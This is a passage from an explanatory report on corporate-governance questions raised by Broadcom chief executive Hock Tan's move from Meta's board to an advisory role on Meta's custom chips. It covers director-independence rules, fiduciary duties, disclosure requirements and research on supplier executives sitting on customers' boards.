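Kimmitt's position at WilmerHale also differed greatly from Tan's at Broadcom. Kimmitt is not a partner and has done no legal work for Meta while on its board. WilmerHale keeps him away from its Meta cases, and none of his pay from the firm depends on Meta's fees. Meta adds that he has no influence over its choice of lawyers. Broadcom could hardly have offered similar assurances about Tan, who ran the company, was responsible for its business with Meta and held a fortune in its shares. Meta's board may have had good reasons for its finding, such as Broadcom's many other customers, but it has not explained them to shareholders.

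### Nasdaq's 5% test

Under Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2), a company's board cannot call a director independent if it believes the director has a relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The rule also disqualifies some directors regardless of the board's opinion, including anyone the company has employed in the past three years and anyone who received more than $120,000 from it, apart from directors' pay, in any twelve months of that period.

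The independence rule that mattered for Tan concerns business dealings. It disqualifies a director who is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that trades with the company, if payments in either direction are large enough. The limit is 5% of the recipient's consolidated gross revenue for the year or $200,000, whichever is more, and it applies to the current fiscal year and each of the three before it. Only the payments are subject to this look-back, so a director who had already left the other organisation would pass.

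Broadcom (2025) reported revenue of $63.9 billion for fiscal 2025. Five per cent of that is about $3.2 billion, so Meta's payments of about $2.3 billion were some $900 million below the limit. The table compares earlier and later years. Its percentages are approximate because Meta reports payments by calendar year and Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November.

| Broadcom's fiscal year | Broadcom's revenue | 5% of revenue | Meta's payments as a share of revenue |
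|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $35.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.4% |
| 2024 | $51.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 1.9% |
| 2025 | $63.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 3.6% |
| 2026 | about $105.9 billion, partly forecast | $5.3 billion | not public |
| 2027 | about $167 billion, extrapolated | $8.3 billion | not public |

The test measures how much the recipient depends on the money, so executives of very large suppliers pass it more easily. Broadcom's software business made it easier still, because it brought in $27.0 billion of the 2025 revenue but has little to do with Meta's chips. Meta's payments were 6.2% of Broadcom's semiconductor revenue, which was $36.9 billion. That did not break the rule, which uses the whole company's revenue, but it better shows how important Meta was to the part of Broadcom that served it.

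The New York Stock Exchange sets a lower limit. Under its rules, a director who works for a supplier is not independent if the company's payments to that supplier in any of the past three fiscal years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the supplier's revenue, whichever is greater. Meta's payments were just under 2% of Broadcom's revenue in 2024 and well over 2% in 2025. If Meta had been listed on that exchange, its board could not have called Tan independent in April 2026.

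### What Meta would have had to pay to cross the limit

The estimates that follow are calculations from public figures. Neither company has given the 5% limit as a reason for Tan's departure.

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $71.1 billion for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 and forecast $34.8 billion for the fourth. The total of about $105.9 billion puts the limit at about $5.3 billion. To cross it, Meta would have had to pay Broadcom 2.3 times as much as in 2025. The payments had grown at almost exactly that rate in 2025, and another year of the same growth would have taken them to about $5.4 billion. That is so close to the limit that the rounding in Meta's published figure could determine whether the payments crossed it.

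The limit looked lower in April, when Tan gave notice. Broadcom had reported only its first quarter, with revenue of $19.3 billion. Four quarters at that rate would have put the limit at about $3.9 billion, which Meta could have reached by raising its payments about 70%. Anyone who expected growth would have used a higher figure, but few would have predicted that Broadcom's third-quarter revenue would be 86% higher than a year earlier.

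Meta's spending under the new agreement is harder to estimate. AMD's valuation of its own order from Meta implies a price of at least $10 billion per gigawatt. If Broadcom charged $10 billion and Meta's other purchases from Broadcom stayed at their 2025 level, about 0.3 gigawatts delivered within fiscal 2026 would have been enough to cross the limit. Broadcom probably earns less per gigawatt than AMD, so the number of gigawatts needed is likely to be higher.

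The timing of deliveries suggests that Tan's independence would have faced a bigger test in fiscal 2027. Tan told investors in March that Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips and that the next generation would reach multiple gigawatts "in 2027 and beyond" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Broadcom's growth raises the limit for that year. According to the investment platform INDmoney, the company now expects $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. If its other businesses stay at their latest quarterly level, total revenue would be about $167 billion and the limit about $8.3 billion. At AMD's minimum price, one gigawatt delivered that year would exceed the limit. At half that price, it would take about 1.7 gigawatts.

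Tan would therefore have had a fair chance of failing the test by 2027 if the rollout went to plan. Payments above the limit in fiscal 2027 would have kept him from counting as independent until the end of fiscal 2030 or until he stopped running Broadcom, whichever came first.

Two features of the rule make any forecast less certain. It counts payments, not commitments, so the 14 April agreement had no effect on the test until Meta began to pay for the chips. It also refers to payments made to the supplier, but Meta's $2.3 billion includes Broadcom components it bought indirectly. If money paid to Broadcom through another manufacturer does not count, Tan was further from the limit than these figures suggest.

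### The stricter rule for audit committees

Members of an audit committee must also satisfy the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10A-3, which Congress required in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The rule, published in eCFR as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, bars members from being affiliated persons of the company or accepting any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from it, apart from pay for work on the board and its committees.

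Affiliation depends on control. A person does not count as controlling a company if they are not an executive officer of it and own no more than 10% of any class of its voting shares. Tan, who held a few thousand Meta shares, easily met this condition.

The ban on fees was more relevant to him because it covers indirect payments. These include fees to a member's spouse or young children, and fees to a firm in which the member is a partner or executive officer, if that firm provides the company with accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services. Tan was an executive officer of Broadcom, so whether he complied depended on what Broadcom sold to Meta.

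The rule's list does not include chips. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it said that the rule did not cover other commercial relationships and that it expected the stock exchanges to restrict them. Some commenters had wanted the SEC to set every independence requirement itself, but it instead added its own conditions to the exchanges' tests. Nasdaq's 5% limit was therefore the only numerical cap on what Meta could pay Broadcom while Tan sat on the committee.

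Broadcom's services are less clear-cut. Engineers who lay out a chip presumably also advise the customer on what is feasible. The rule does not define consulting, and the commission refused to exempt small amounts, so a single modest consulting contract could have disqualified Tan. But the commission said it meant a narrow class of services, and its examples of providers were law firms, accountants, consultancies, investment banks and financial advisers. A company that engineers and sells chips does not fit that description well. Meta's board determined that Tan met the standard, and that seems the better reading of the rule.

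It is still odd that the committee could include the chief executive of a company that Meta paid $2.3 billion, but not a partner in a law firm that Meta paid $10,000 a year for legal advice. The rule was meant to cover fees that could serve as a disguised salary or make a committee member dependent on management, not payments to large suppliers.

A paid advisory role would have disqualified Tan from the committee immediately. The rule bars members from accepting any advisory fee from the company, however small, even for advice on chips rather than accounts. He was still a member when Meta announced the new role on 14 April, so he could not have accepted payment for it until he left the committee in May. Under the rule, exchanges may let members stay for a limited time if they lose independence for reasons outside their control, but that exception would not cover a member who chose to accept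 a paid job.

Unpaid advice would not have broken the SEC's rule, although the board would have had to consider it in its general judgment of Tan's independence. He could also have left the committee and taken a fee while remaining a director, but Nasdaq's limit of $120,000 in any twelve months would then have applied.

### What Zuckerberg's control excuses

Because Meta is a controlled company, Nasdaq does not require it to have a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee, or independent directors in charge of nominations. Meta has chosen to have all three. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which must have at least three members, all of them normally independent under both Nasdaq's tests and the SEC's rule. Independent directors must also meet regularly without management.

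Tan could therefore have lost his independence and stayed on the board. The other 12 outside directors would still have made up a large majority of the 14. He would normally have had to give up his committee seat, though Nasdaq lets a company keep one non-independent committee member for up to two years in exceptional circumstances. Even if he was likely to cross the 5% limit, it does not explain his departure very well, because Meta could have moved him off the committee.

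Zuckerberg's voting control does not exempt Meta from the requirements of a privacy settlement. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused it of deceiving users about their control over personal data. Every member of the audit and privacy committee must meet the order's independence requirements and its baseline requirements on privacy and compliance. The independence requirements also apply to members of the compensation, nominating and governance committee, which alone can recommend who joins or leaves the audit and privacy committee. Meta therefore probably could not use Nasdaq's exemption to fill the compensation committee with insiders.

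Tan came under these requirements as a member of the audit and privacy committee. The committee oversees the employees who run Meta's privacy programme and the choice of an outside assessor, and it reviews the assessor's report every two years. If the board had stopped regarding Tan as independent, it might have had to answer to the FTC as well as to Nasdaq.

### Who reviewed the Broadcom deals

Under Meta's policy, directors and other insiders may not enter into a related-party transaction with the company without the audit and privacy committee's consent. The legal department reviews each proposal first and sends the committee those worth more than $120,000 in which the insider has a direct or indirect material interest. If a deal went ahead without approval, the committee can ratify, change or cancel it. Meta's public description of the policy gives no standard for approval, such as a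 comparison with rival bids.

Because Tan sat on the committee, either he had to recuse himself from decisions about Broadcom or the compensation, nominating and governance committee had to make them. His recusal would have left Nancy Killefer and Tracey Travis to decide. The other committee consisted of Peggy Alford, John Elkann, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu, according to the membership Meta listed in April. Meta does not disclose which option it used for the purchases in 2025 or for the agreement of April 2026.

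Both routes keep Tan out of the decision, which also means deciding without the knowledge Zuckerberg had recruited him for. None of the six directors involved in the two routes was known for chip expertise, so they would have had to rely on Meta's managers or hire outside experts to judge whether Broadcom's prices and schedules were reasonable.

The policy also would not normally cover Meta's orders from Broadcom's competitors, because it applies to transactions in which an insider has an interest. Broadcom might still lose business as a result of such orders, and Meta had announced several by mid-April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). A director's duty of loyalty would normally lead someone in Tan's position to step out of discussions about these deals, but Meta has not reported whether he did.

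Two existing directors, Alford and Arnold, were to replace Tan and Travis on the committee in May. Killefer remained as chair and was the only continuing member. According to Fintool, Travis had chaired the audit committee that existed before the 2025 reorganisation, so her departure took away more experience of Meta's accounts than Tan's did. Alford is eBay's finance chief and, like Killefer, qualifies as a financial expert under the SEC's rules. Arnold also sits on the risk and strategy committee, which assesses strategic partnerships. He can now follow a chip deal as both a strategic choice and an accounting matter, and unlike Tan, he does not run the company that sells the chips.

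### How proxy advisers would class Tan

Many investment funds take advice on how to vote from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two largest proxy advisers. Both firms apply their own definitions of independence, which can be stricter than those of the exchanges.

For ordinary business dealings, ISS follows the exchange on which the company is listed, using the 5% limit for Nasdaq companies and the 2% limit for those on the New York Stock Exchange. Meta is listed on Nasdaq, so Tan would pass. Glass Lewis is much stricter and treats a director as "affiliated" if they are an executive of a business whose dealings with the company exceed 1% of either side's revenue. Meta's payments to Broadcom exceeded that level in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

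Glass Lewis generally recommends voting against affiliated directors who sit on audit committees, including at controlled companies. Under that policy, Tan would probably have faced a negative recommendation in 2026 if he had stood again and kept his committee seat. The same reasoning would have applied at the two previous annual meetings. The proxy advisers sell their reports to clients, and how they classified Tan is unconfirmed.

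Both firms set far lower limits for professional services, including legal work. Glass Lewis uses $120,000 a year for directors employed by a firm that the company pays, so it would probably treat Kimmitt as affiliated too. ISS uses $10,000, and it generally disregards a lawyer's "of counsel" position only if the firm pays the lawyer little or nothing, or if the lawyer is a retired partner. Kimmitt could fail the ISS test while Tan passed, depending on how ISS classifies Kimmitt's job at WilmerHale.

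## What changes when a director becomes an adviser?

When Tan left Meta's board on 27 May 2026, he lost his vote on the company's decisions and no longer owed it most of his legal duties as a director. But his new job is to advise Meta on chips, a subject on which a director in his position would often have had to recuse himself.

| | As a director | As an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | one vote on the board | none |
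| Legal duties to Meta | care and loyalty under Delaware law | mainly those in his contract |
| Information | a right to inspect company records | whatever Meta chooses to share |
| Confidentiality | part of his duty to the company | contract and trade secret law |
| Who can remove him | shareholders, which in practice means Zuckerberg | presumably Meta's management |
| Pay | a published policy, with a cap of $1 million a year after the first year | terms not public |
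| Public reporting | his pay, his Meta shares and Meta's payments to Broadcom | very little after 2027 |

The right-hand column describes an adviser's usual position, because Meta has not published Tan's terms.

### Legal duties

Meta is a Delaware corporation, so its directors have two main duties under Delaware law. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests and those of any other business. A director with a stake in a deal must tell the board the important facts about it. The company can still make the deal, which is largely safe from challenge if informed directors with no stake in it approve it in good faith, or if its terms are fair.

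As a director of both Meta and Broadcom, Tan owed loyalty to two companies. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who sit on two boards owe each company full loyalty. Tan could not be fully loyal to both while Meta and Broadcom negotiated a price, so the practical solution was for him to stay out of the decision.

Shareholders can enforce these duties by suing directors on the company's behalf. Meta shareholders brought such a suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the parties agreed to settle in November 2025, according to the *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Meta's charter limits directors' liability for damages as far as Delaware law allows, which protects them if they were careless but not if they were disloyal or acted in bad faith. Meta also insures its directors and covers many of their legal costs, and it acknowledges in its proxy statement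 that these protections may discourage shareholders from suing.

An adviser normally takes on none of these duties. Someone with authority to negotiate or sign contracts for a company owes it loyalty as its agent, but a person who only gives advice is usually bound only by their contract and the general law on fraud and trade secrets. Meta could write a duty of loyalty into Tan's contract, though he could hardly accept a broad one while running Broadcom. The move therefore ends his divided loyalty in law, because he now owes a full duty only to Broadcom and must favour it where the two companies' interests differ.

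### Information and accountability

Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their job. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) also encourage them to speak directly to any manager and expect them to read the papers sent out before each meeting. When Tan left the board, he lost this access to information about Meta's accounts, legal cases and general strategy.

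Tan may now learn more about Meta's chips than he did as a director. Board papers usually summarise a programme, and a director who steps aside from chip deals misses much of the detail. An adviser on the chip roadmap has a reason to ask for it, because he may need to see performance targets, demand forecasts and delivery dates several years ahead.

The guidelines treat confidentiality as part of directors' duties to the company, and it covers everything non-public they learn on the board. Leaving the board did not free Tan to use what he had learned there, because a former director must still protect the company's secrets. A confidentiality agreement is probably the main protection for anything Meta has told him since.

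Shareholders can also no longer vote against Tan each year. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis (2025) recommended withholding votes from him at the May 2025 meeting because he was an affiliate or insider on a committee. It supported John Arnold, who had joined the board with Tan.

Meta's special review of Broadcom deals has probably lapsed too. Its related-party policy required independent directors to approve those deals while Tan was on the board, but it does not cover a supplier whose chief executive is only an adviser. The full board still reviews significant transactions, presumably including any large chip order, but it does so for business reasons and not because of Tan's conflict of interest.

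### Does the new role reduce the conflict?

The best argument for the change is that a supplier should not help supervise its customer. Meta's board oversees management, including the people who choose chip suppliers and negotiate with them. Even if Tan recused himself from every Broadcom deal, those managers were still under pressure because they knew Broadcom's chief executive was one of the directors overseeing them. Now they can turn Broadcom down without disappointing a member of their own board.

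The case against it is that Meta has asked Tan to give guidance on its custom chip roadmap and "help shape the future of our infrastructure investments". The roadmap affects how much design work Meta needs, and the investments affect how many accelerators and network switches it buys. Broadcom sells all of these. The announcement gives Tan no authority over anyone, so Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* overstates the role in describing it as allowing him to "control" Meta's custom chip plans. But Zuckerberg makes the final decisions at Meta and was taking Tan's advice before putting him on the board, so Tan could have a lot of influence without any formal power.

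Defenders of the arrangement can fairly reply that Meta's management makes the decisions, and that Meta has experienced chip engineers who can test what Tan tells them and other suppliers to compare with Broadcom. But Tan's advice would be most useful on questions where he knows more than Meta's engineers do, and Meta is least able to check his answers to those questions.

They can also point out that the conflict of interest is open, since everyone at Meta knows that Tan runs Broadcom and can treat his advice with caution. It is much harder to know how much caution is right. A manager who ignores him may lose good advice, and one who discounts his advice only slightly may still favour Broadcom.

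The most practical defence of Tan's advisory role is that the two companies have to share plans anyway. Broadcom cannot help design a chip without knowing what Meta wants from it, and the chief executives of a large supplier and a large customer would talk regularly whatever their titles. This justifies close contact over chips Broadcom already has contracts to work on, but it is less convincing when Meta is choosing its next designer or deciding how much to spend on custom accelerators instead of GPUs. Suppliers normally argue their case on such questions as bidders, whereas Tan can now do so as Meta's adviser.

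### An example: choosing the designer of a later chip

Suppose that in 2027 Meta is choosing a partner for an MTIA generation due in 2030, after the current plans end. Broadcom asks $9 billion for the work and the chips, and a rival such as MediaTek asks $8 billion. The rival might deliver a year late, which would cost Meta $3 billion. These figures are invented.

The rival is the better choice if the chance of a delay is below one in three, because the expected cost of the delay is then less than the $1 billion saving. Meta's engineers put the chance at 20%, which makes the expected cost $600 million, so they prefer the rival. Tan puts it at 50%, because he doubts that the rival's high-speed links will work at this scale. Meta's managers respect both opinions and use the average, 35%. That raises the expected cost to $1.05 billion, which makes Broadcom the slightly better choice.

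Tan might be right, or he might sincerely believe an estimate that is too high. But if the engineers were right, his advice cost Meta an expected $400 million. His financial interest also favors Broadcom. If Broadcom made a $4 billion profit on the order, his Broadcom shares would give him a claim on roughly $700,000 of it. The Meta shares he held in April would give him a claim on little more than $1,000 of a $1 billion saving.

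Meta could lose money even if it never asked for Tan's opinion of the rival. If he saw the rival's $8 billion price during his advisory work, Broadcom could bid slightly below it when it might otherwise have gone down to $7 billion. Meta would then pay almost $1 billion more.

A director in Tan's position would normally have left the discussion, and his duty of loyalty would have forbidden him to use the rival's price. With an adviser, Meta has to create those protections itself. It could leave him out of the choice of partner, keep other companies' bids and designs from him, and ask an expert with no stake in the result to check any important claim he makes. Meta could still ask him what Broadcom can build and when.

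### Broadcom's other customers

Tan's other conflict is between Meta and its competitors. Eight days before the Meta deal, Anthropic announced an agreement with Broadcom and Google for 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027, SiliconANGLE reports. In June, Tan attributed a 143% rise in Broadcom's AI chip revenue to purchases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Tech Times' *Broadcom Pivots to Chips Only* (2026). At about the same time, *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative* (Hsiao, 2026) reported progress on OpenAI's chip and more work for Anthropic.

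These customers have reason to worry about their secrets, because a chip roadmap can show competitors what kinds of model a company expects to run, how much computing capacity it will have and when. The customers also compete for Broadcom's engineers and for scarce memory and factory capacity, so favouring one can delay another.

Custom chip designers usually protect customers with confidentiality agreements, separate engineering teams and restricted access to design files. The customer often owns the logical design of its chip, which stops the supplier from reusing it for someone else. Broadcom's contracts with these four customers are not public, so outsiders can't tell which protections each one has.

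Such barriers work better for engineers than for a chief executive. An engineer on MTIA never needs to open a file about Google's TPUs, but Tan has to know roughly what every large customer wants, and by when, to decide which projects get people and parts. No internal barrier can separate what he learns advising Meta from what he knows as head of Google's supplier.

Broadcom's commercial interest is probably the strongest protection. Its AI business depends on customers that compete with each other trusting it with their plans, and a proven leak could cost it far more than any one customer would pay for the information. This gives Tan a good reason not to pass on secrets. Broadcom's interest protects less well against quiet favouritism, such as giving one customer the first delivery of scarce memory, because the others would struggle to detect it.

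Leaving Meta's board should make Tan's conflict of interest easier to manage. As a director, he could hear Meta's wider plans for competing with Google and OpenAI, and he owed Meta a duty of loyalty that might conflict with his promises to those companies. For example, if Google's orders had suggested a coming memory shortage, he would have had reason to warn Meta's board but would have had to keep Google's information confidential. An adviser usually has no general duty to volunteer such information.

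### What Meta will have to report

Meta's payments to Broadcom became public because of Item 404(a) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must include in their filings. Item 404(a) requires a company to describe any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. The company must name the person, explain the interest and give the approximate amount. Related persons include directors, board candidates, executive officers, their close relatives, and shareholders with more than 5% of a class of voting stock.

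Tan had such an interest because he ran Broadcom. A seat on its board, a stake of less than 10%, or both would not have been enough.

Item 404(a) applies to transactions since the start of the company's last fiscal year and to those it is currently proposing. Meta's 2026 proxy statement does not mention the expanded partnership, but Meta may have considered its general reference to "certain arrangements" with Broadcom sufficient.

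The 2027 proxy statement must still report payments for 2026, because the rule covers anyone who was a director at any time in the reporting period, and Tan was one for almost five months of the year. The rule sets no cutoff when a director leaves, so the natural reading is that Meta must include the whole year's payments. If Meta keeps to its usual schedule, the figure will appear in April 2027.

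The same document should show whether Meta paid Tan for advice in 2026. The SEC's rules on directors' pay cover everyone who served on the board during the year, and they require companies to report consulting fees as other compensation. Meta's 2025 pay table, for instance, includes Dina Powell McCormick, who left the board that December.

Starting in 2028, Meta will probably no longer have to report its payments to Broadcom, because that year's proxy statement will cover transactions since January 2027, after Tan left the board. Broadcom has also expressed a nonbinding interest in buying Meta stock, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). A purchase would not change the reporting requirement unless Broadcom held more than 5% of Meta's stock, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

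The required reports are therefore likely to end just before the largest payments begin, because Tan expects the next MTIA generation to reach multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond. Broadcom must disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total, but accounting rules do not require it to name the customer. If Broadcom's revenue reaches about $167 billion in fiscal 2027, that threshold will be nearly $17 billion, more than seven times what Meta paid in 2025. If Meta pays less than that, outsiders will have to rely on what the two companies choose to reveal.

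### Tan's unvested stock

Tan almost certainly lost about 1,170 Meta stock units, worth roughly $770,000 at the end-2025 share price. Meta reports that at the end of 2025 he held 600 unvested units from his annual grant and 1,505 from the grant he received on joining the board. One quarterly instalment of the joining grant was 167 units, according to a Form 4 that Tan filed with the SEC (2025) to report changes in his holdings as an insider.

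The annual grant and one instalment were due to vest on 15 May 2026, twelve days before Tan left the board. Together they totalled about 770 units, worth about $500,000 at the end-2025 price. He would have lost both if he had resigned when the chip deal was announced, although the sum was small compared with his Broadcom fortune.

Whether Tan kept the seven later instalments depends on what Meta counts as "continued service". According to Meta's proxy statement, his units vest only while he is a member of its board, whereas executives' grants require continued service "to us". The difference suggests that advising Meta is not enough for a director's grant to keep vesting.

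Powell McCormick's case supports this reading. She had 2,037 unvested units when she resigned from the board, and Meta cancelled all of them that day, although she went on to advise the company. Meta's board could have made an exception for Tan, but there is no sign that it did. His Form 4 filings may never show whether he lost his units, because SEC rules generally do not require insiders to report cancelled stock units for which they received nothing. Meta disclosed Powell McCormick's loss in a note to its table of directors' pay, so any confirmation of Tan's is most likely to appear in the 2027 proxy statement.

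### Why the Clayton Act did not apply

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the best-known US restriction on shared directors, did not prevent Tan from serving on both boards. Passed in 1914, it bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above certain sizes. It is meant to stop competitors from using a shared director to fix prices or divide up customers. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board as the companies increasingly competed. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the overlap.

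Meta is Broadcom's customer. It designs MTIA for its own data centres and does not compete with Broadcom to sell chips. The two companies have opposing interests on price, so the main danger of a shared director was that one company's shareholders might get a worse deal, a concern that falls under Delaware's duty of loyalty. Section 8 could become relevant if Meta began selling accelerators to others, but it would normally not cover an outside adviser.

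Broadcom's customers compete with one another, but Tan was not a director or officer of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Supplying several competitors is ordinary and lawful. A different law, the Sherman Act, could apply if competitors used their common supplier to coordinate prices or plans, but that would require evidence of an agreement between them.

### Other people who changed roles at Meta

Powell McCormick left Meta's board on 19 December 2025. She was considering an advisory role focused on investments and strategic counsel, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Board Member Powell McCormick Resigns After Eight Months* (2025). She is now Meta's president and vice chairman, so she again owes the company legal duties, and it must disclose any related-party transactions with her. As an adviser, Tan is not subject to those duties or that disclosure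 rule, while he continues to run Broadcom.

Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer from 2008 to 2022, announced in January 2024 that she would leave the board that May and become an informal adviser. Her case and Powell McCormick's show that Meta often keeps in touch with departing directors this way. Unlike Tan, though, neither woman ran one of Meta's large chip suppliers.

Patrick Collison is a closer comparison, although he was an adviser first and then joined the board. He runs Stripe, which processes payments for Meta, and he belonged to the Meta Advisory Group in 2024 and 2025. Meta had therefore already taken advice from the head of a supplier. But it uses Stripe on standard terms, and the group gave general advice on technology and growth, whereas Tan is advising Meta on the kind of chip that Broadcom helps it design.

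## What do studies find about suppliers' executives on customers' boards?

Several studies find that companies with a supplier's executive on the board perform better than similar companies without one, but the evidence that the director causes the difference is weak. A rare test based on a change in the law suggests the opposite effect, because American railroads rose slightly in value after Congress stopped them from buying from companies with which they shared a director.

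Researchers have tested whether a supplier's executive on a customer's board helps or harms the customer. The executive may bring knowledge the board lacks and make the supplier more willing to invest in products for that customer. The executive may also steer orders to their employer, or be less strict with the managers who place them.

### Knowledge and joint investment

*Board Expertise* (Dass, Kini and colleagues, 2014) studied directors who are also officers or directors of companies in industries the firm buys from or sells to. After correcting for the way firms choose directors, it found that firms with such directors had higher return on assets (profit relative to assets) and higher Tobin's Q (market value relative to the value of assets). The gains were substantially larger at firms with severe information problems. Share prices also rose when firms announced these appointments.

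Related industries include far more companies than a firm's own suppliers. *Board composition and contracting frictions* (Minnick and Raman, 2014) reports that only about 1.2% of the firms in that sample had a director from an actual supplier or customer. The result therefore probably owes more to directors whose companies had nothing to sell to the firm. It supports putting a chip executive on Meta's board, but is little evidence on whether to choose one whose company sells chips to Meta. Dass and colleagues warn that directors from actual or potential suppliers bring conflicts of interest and may leak information to rivals.

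*Should a firm bring a supplier into the boardroom?*, published in 2023, comes closer to Meta's arrangement. It covers 353 business-to-business companies from the S&P 500 and S&P MidCap indexes between 2007 and 2015. The researchers searched proxy statements for directors whose employers sold to the company, and found one at about a fifth of the companies. They estimate that such a director raised return on assets by about 11% at the average company, 25% at companies with slow-moving inventory and 3% at highly diversified ones.

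The improvement came from lower costs, with no clear change in revenue. This is some evidence that supplier directors don't make customers overpay, but the result is an average, so some customers may still have overpaid.

An executive may also contribute more to another company's board than an independent director of the same company would. The American Marketing Association's *Why You Should Invite a Customer to Serve on Your Board* (2019) describes research on the reverse case, customers on suppliers' boards. The supplier's performance rose by 12.2% if the person was an executive of the customer and by 4.4% if they were one of its independent directors. These percentages may not hold for suppliers' executives on customers' boards, because a customer's executive knows about future demand and a supplier's executive has different knowledge.

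The argument about joint investment begins with a supplier that designs a part for one customer and can't easily sell it to anyone else. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can press for a lower price, and no contract covers every delay or change of design. A supplier that expects this may invest too little. A seat on the customer's board could reassure the supplier by letting it see the customer's plans and giving both sides practice in settling problems.

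*How Shared Directors Can Prevent the Post-Investment Squeeze in Supply Chains* (Hann and Subasi, 2026) reports evidence that fits this argument, from research with Yue Zheng. Suppliers were more likely to share a director with a customer when their innovation was highly tailored to that customer, especially if the customer had many other suppliers. When the companies shared a director, the supplier's research spending followed the customer's growth opportunities more closely, and the relationship tended to last longer. A long relationship may show that the two companies trust each other, but it may also show that the customer failed to switch when a rival had a better offer. A shared director also need not be an executive of the supplier.

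Minnick and Raman studied 1,733 relationships between listed US customers and suppliers from 2001 to 2009. In about 4% of their observations, an executive or director of the supplier sat on the customer's board. Minnick and Raman used a supplier's spending on research, and separately on selling and administration, as a sign of how much it was investing in products for particular customers. Suppliers that spent more were more likely to have a seat, and those more likely to have a seat spent more. The final version of their paper, *Board Composition and Relationship-Specific Investments by Customers and Suppliers* (2017), adds that this investment increased after the appointment.

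The pattern was about equally strong whether the supplier's representative sat on a committee that monitors management, such as audit, or one that advises it, such as strategy. So Tan's place on Meta's audit committee did not rule out this benefit. But a supplier's total research budget is only a rough measure of what it spends on one customer, and the study does not test whether customers with a supplier on the board paid higher or lower prices.

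### Steered purchases and weaker oversight

The railroad evidence comes from *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early 20th Century United States* (Frydman and Hilt, 2016). Section 10 of the Clayton Act, which is separate from the Act's rule on competitors, barred railroads from dealing with companies that shared a director or executive with them. Congress passed it in 1914 but kept postponing it. It took effect in January 1921, after President Wilson unexpectedly vetoed another delay. The railroads had not chosen the date, so a change in their value soon afterwards is more likely to reflect the law than their own plans.

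Railroads that had shared directors with equipment suppliers rose somewhat in value, which Frydman and Hilt take as a sign that self-dealing in supply contracts may have harmed them. But at a railroad that had relied to an average degree on bankers on its board to sell its bonds, investment fell by about 28% relative to its 1920 level and Tobin's Q fell by about 2%. The bankers had apparently helped these railroads by watching over managers and reassuring investors.

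The law let a company keep a seat on a customer's board or keep selling to that customer, but not both. Many bankers resigned from railroads' boards so that they could go on selling the railroads' bonds. Similarly, Broadcom kept Meta's business after Tan left Meta's board, although no law required him to leave.

The supplier result is a century old and a small part of a study about banks, which used 71 railroads in its main comparisons. Writing for the London School of Economics, Frydman and Hilt caution that investors now have better legal protection and more information, so their findings may apply best to countries where protection is weak. They make this point about bankers, but it is at least as true of suppliers, because a company's deals with its directors' firms now face disclosure and independence rules.

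Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010), in *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions*, compared S&P 1500 companies in 2001 and found significantly lower valuations among those that disclosed related-party transactions. Badly run companies may make more of these deals and also deserve lower valuations, so the comparison does not show that the deals lowered the valuations. It also covers many kinds of transaction, including loans to insiders, which Congress banned in 2002.

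Zuckerberg's control of Meta makes research on founder-led companies relevant. Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?* that founder-led family firms were more likely than others to make related-party deals. Investors generally valued these firms more highly than others, but the premium was smaller if they disclosed such deals, particularly opportunistic ones. Meta's purchases from Broadcom look less opportunistic than many, since they began before Tan joined the board and served an obvious business need.

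Another study by Kohlbeck and Mayhew is relevant to Tan's work on the audit committee. It links deals with directors, officers and major shareholders to a poor "tone at the top" and to managers who seek lower-quality audits, according to Jorgensen and Morley's *Discussion of “Are related party transactions red flags?”* (2017). The evidence comes from corrections to past accounts and from audit fees, which can also vary for innocent reasons. No one has reported such problems at Meta in connection with Tan.

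*Supply chain representation on the board of directors and firm performance* (Barker, Hofer and Dobrzykowski, 2024) finds that, in a large set of companies, directors from suppliers and customers added value in some cases and were associated with lower performance in others. The difference depended on how many company insiders were on the board and how much of the directors' pay was tied to results. Meta had one insider among its 14 directors in April 2026, and stock made up about 78% of Tan's Meta pay for 2025, though that stock mattered little compared with his Broadcom fortune.

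### Whether the director causes the difference

When companies appoint a supplier's executive to their board, they tend to choose an important supplier, often one whose business with them is already growing. Broadcom was already a key supplier when Meta chose Tan, so the later growth in Meta's payments to Broadcom does not show what he contributed.

Researchers try to solve this with an instrument, which is something that affects whether a company has such a director but can't affect its performance in any other way. The 2023 study used two instruments, the share of companies in the same industry with a supplier on the board and the share of a company's directors who sat on another board with a supplier director. It also used two matching methods, which compare companies that look alike apart from the supplier director.

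| Method | Estimated effect on return on assets |
|---|---|
| No correction for selection | 0.023 |
| Instrument based on the industry | 0.033 |
| Instrument based on directors' other boards | 0.072 |
| Matching on industry, revenue and year | 0.018 |
| Matching on a wider set of characteristics | 0.017 |

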